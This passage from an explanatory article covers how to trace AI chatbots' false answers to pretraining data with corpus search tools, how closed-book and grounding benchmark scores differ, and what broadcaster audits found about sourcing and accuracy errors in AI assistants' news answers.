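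The remaining checks sort the 12 replies that were both unsupported and false. The bot answers closed-book questions correctly for 4 of them, gives a different answer each time for 3, and repeats the same false answer for 5. When the developer swaps the texts supplied for these 5, the bot keeps its false answer in 4 cases. The developer then searches the corpus and finds that the false pairing is more common than the true one in 3 of those 4.

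Only 3 of the 100 replies therefore provide good evidence that pretraining bias overrode the text. Bias may have contributed to others, including some of the 18 true additions, but the headline figure of 38% does not show how many.

### Searching the corpus

Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024 by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, can search trillions of words for a phrase without reading them all in order, which would take far too long. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. It halves the remaining list at each step, so each search takes about 43 steps for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The number of entries from the first to the last is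 the number of times the phrase occurs.

The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace (2025) uses this index to find stretches of a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. It keeps the longer and more distinctive ones and displays documents that contain them. It also covers the data used after pretraining, so it can help show whether the model learned a phrase from the web or in fine-tuning.

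An exact match is only a starting point. A search for "first solo album" near *All Things Must Pass* will find pages that correctly call it Harrison's first solo album after the Beatles broke up, but miss pages that make the false claim in other words, such as "his solo debut". Someone has to try several phrasings and read a sample of the results.

Even a careful count can't prove that the documents caused the error. The model may have learned the pairing from other text, or made the mistake for an unrelated reason. Stronger evidence comes from changing how often a pairing appears in training and measuring the effect, as researchers have done with invented people and small models. Doing this for each bad reply from a large model would be too expensive.

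Corpus tracing also requires access to the corpus, and the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish theirs, so researchers who study such models use proxies. Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views, which measure how many people read about a subject, not how often the corpus pairs Barack Obama with Chicago rather than Honolulu. Popularity could not distinguish errors caused by strong associations from correct answers.

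General word frequency has the same weakness. We can't learn which album people call George Harrison's first by counting how often his name appears on the web. The name's frequency on the web may also differ from its frequency in a private corpus after filtering and deduplication, a possibility that Fouilhé and colleagues raised for Qwen3.

A better stand-in would be how often each pairing occurs in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. Other developers probably train on many of the same web pages, so a large imbalance in the open corpus is likely to exist in theirs too. But this is an assumption, and it is weakest for licensed or synthetic text, which an open corpus may not include.

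### Closed-book scores and grounding scores

Closed-book benchmarks differ in how they treat refusals. SimpleQA's usual accuracy score gives no credit for them. In PreciseWikiQA, a HalluLens task with questions generated from Wikipedia pages, Agnimo and colleagues excluded refusals and scored only attempted answers. Another HalluLens task uses questions about things that don't exist, so declining is the only right response.

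Measuring accuracy over only the questions a model attempts, rather than over all questions, can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time and o4-mini only 21%. Accuracy on attempted questions would matter more to a user who wants to avoid false statements.

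Closed-book accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. For the nine models listed earlier from the December 2025 FACTS results, the rank correlation between closed-book accuracy and grounding is 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In 23 of the 36 pairs of models, the same model scored higher on both tests, compared with 18 expected by chance. Without o4-mini, which was last on both tests, the correlation falls to 0.12.

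Nine models is a small sample, and developers have since replaced most of them. But Jeripity Venkata's experiment also suggests that the two abilities are separate. His five models differed in how much they knew, yet all followed a one-sentence document when told to use nothing else. Following a document that short is a much easier task than FACTS Grounding.

A developer choosing a model for a bank's assistant should therefore not rely on a closed-book ranking. The two scores also don't measure how often a model's false answers come from memory when a text is available. Measuring that requires the swap test.

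### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited assistants in ordinary use, with access to current web pages. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Every broadcaster put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the assistants in its own language in May and June 2025.

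They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems affected 31% and accuracy problems 20%, and a response could have both. The gap between assistants came almost entirely from sourcing.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

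All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses. Gemini was about as accurate as the others, though a reader could conclude from the overall figures alone that it made false statements twice as often. Its main fault was that readers couldn't trace its claims. It gave no direct link to a source in 42% of its responses, and in 54% it made an incorrect or unverifiable claim about a source, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to another organization's page.

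The wording of the prompts may have worsened these sourcing problems. Each included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages.

The sourcing and accuracy categories correspond closely, but not exactly, to support and truth. Sourcing problems include missing links and irrelevant sources as well as claims that the cited page doesn't support. An assistant may also have used a page that it didn't cite. The accuracy category includes misquotation, where a response fails to match a source. Of the 1,053 responses with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes.

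Individual answers illustrate the difference better than the totals:

- Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking, so the answer was false and contradicted its source.
- Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The problem here was an old source, and closer adherence to it would not have helped.
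- Gemini credited CBC News with an explanation of the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. This is a sourcing fault whether or not the explanation was correct.

Copilot also named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although the same answer gave the date of his death in April. The date probably came from the Wikipedia page about him that it cited, while the claim that he was still pope may have come from memorized knowledge. The auditors could not test this because they saw only the finished answers and links. They would have needed to know which text Copilot received and to ask the same question with search turned off.

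The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this drop could be due to chance, since the first round had 362 responses and the second had 237. For some assistants, the first round also used paid versions and the second used free ones.

The 2025 audit was still the EBU's main evidence in July 2026. The EBU cited the October 2025 figures when it called for rules on AI and news that month, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

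Two tests from August 2026 looked at a narrower problem, whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported on questions that NPR and the rating company NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

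Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got less reassuring results. Several models repeated false claims about fake images, wars and the royal family, before and after Full Fact published articles about those claims. Neither test's results are comparable with the EBU's figures, because the testers chose questions around known falsehoods. Both mainly test whether answers are true, so they don't show how often the assistants misrepresented the pages they found. Where errors persisted after the articles appeared, the assistants may not have found the corrections, or may have found them and still given the false answer.
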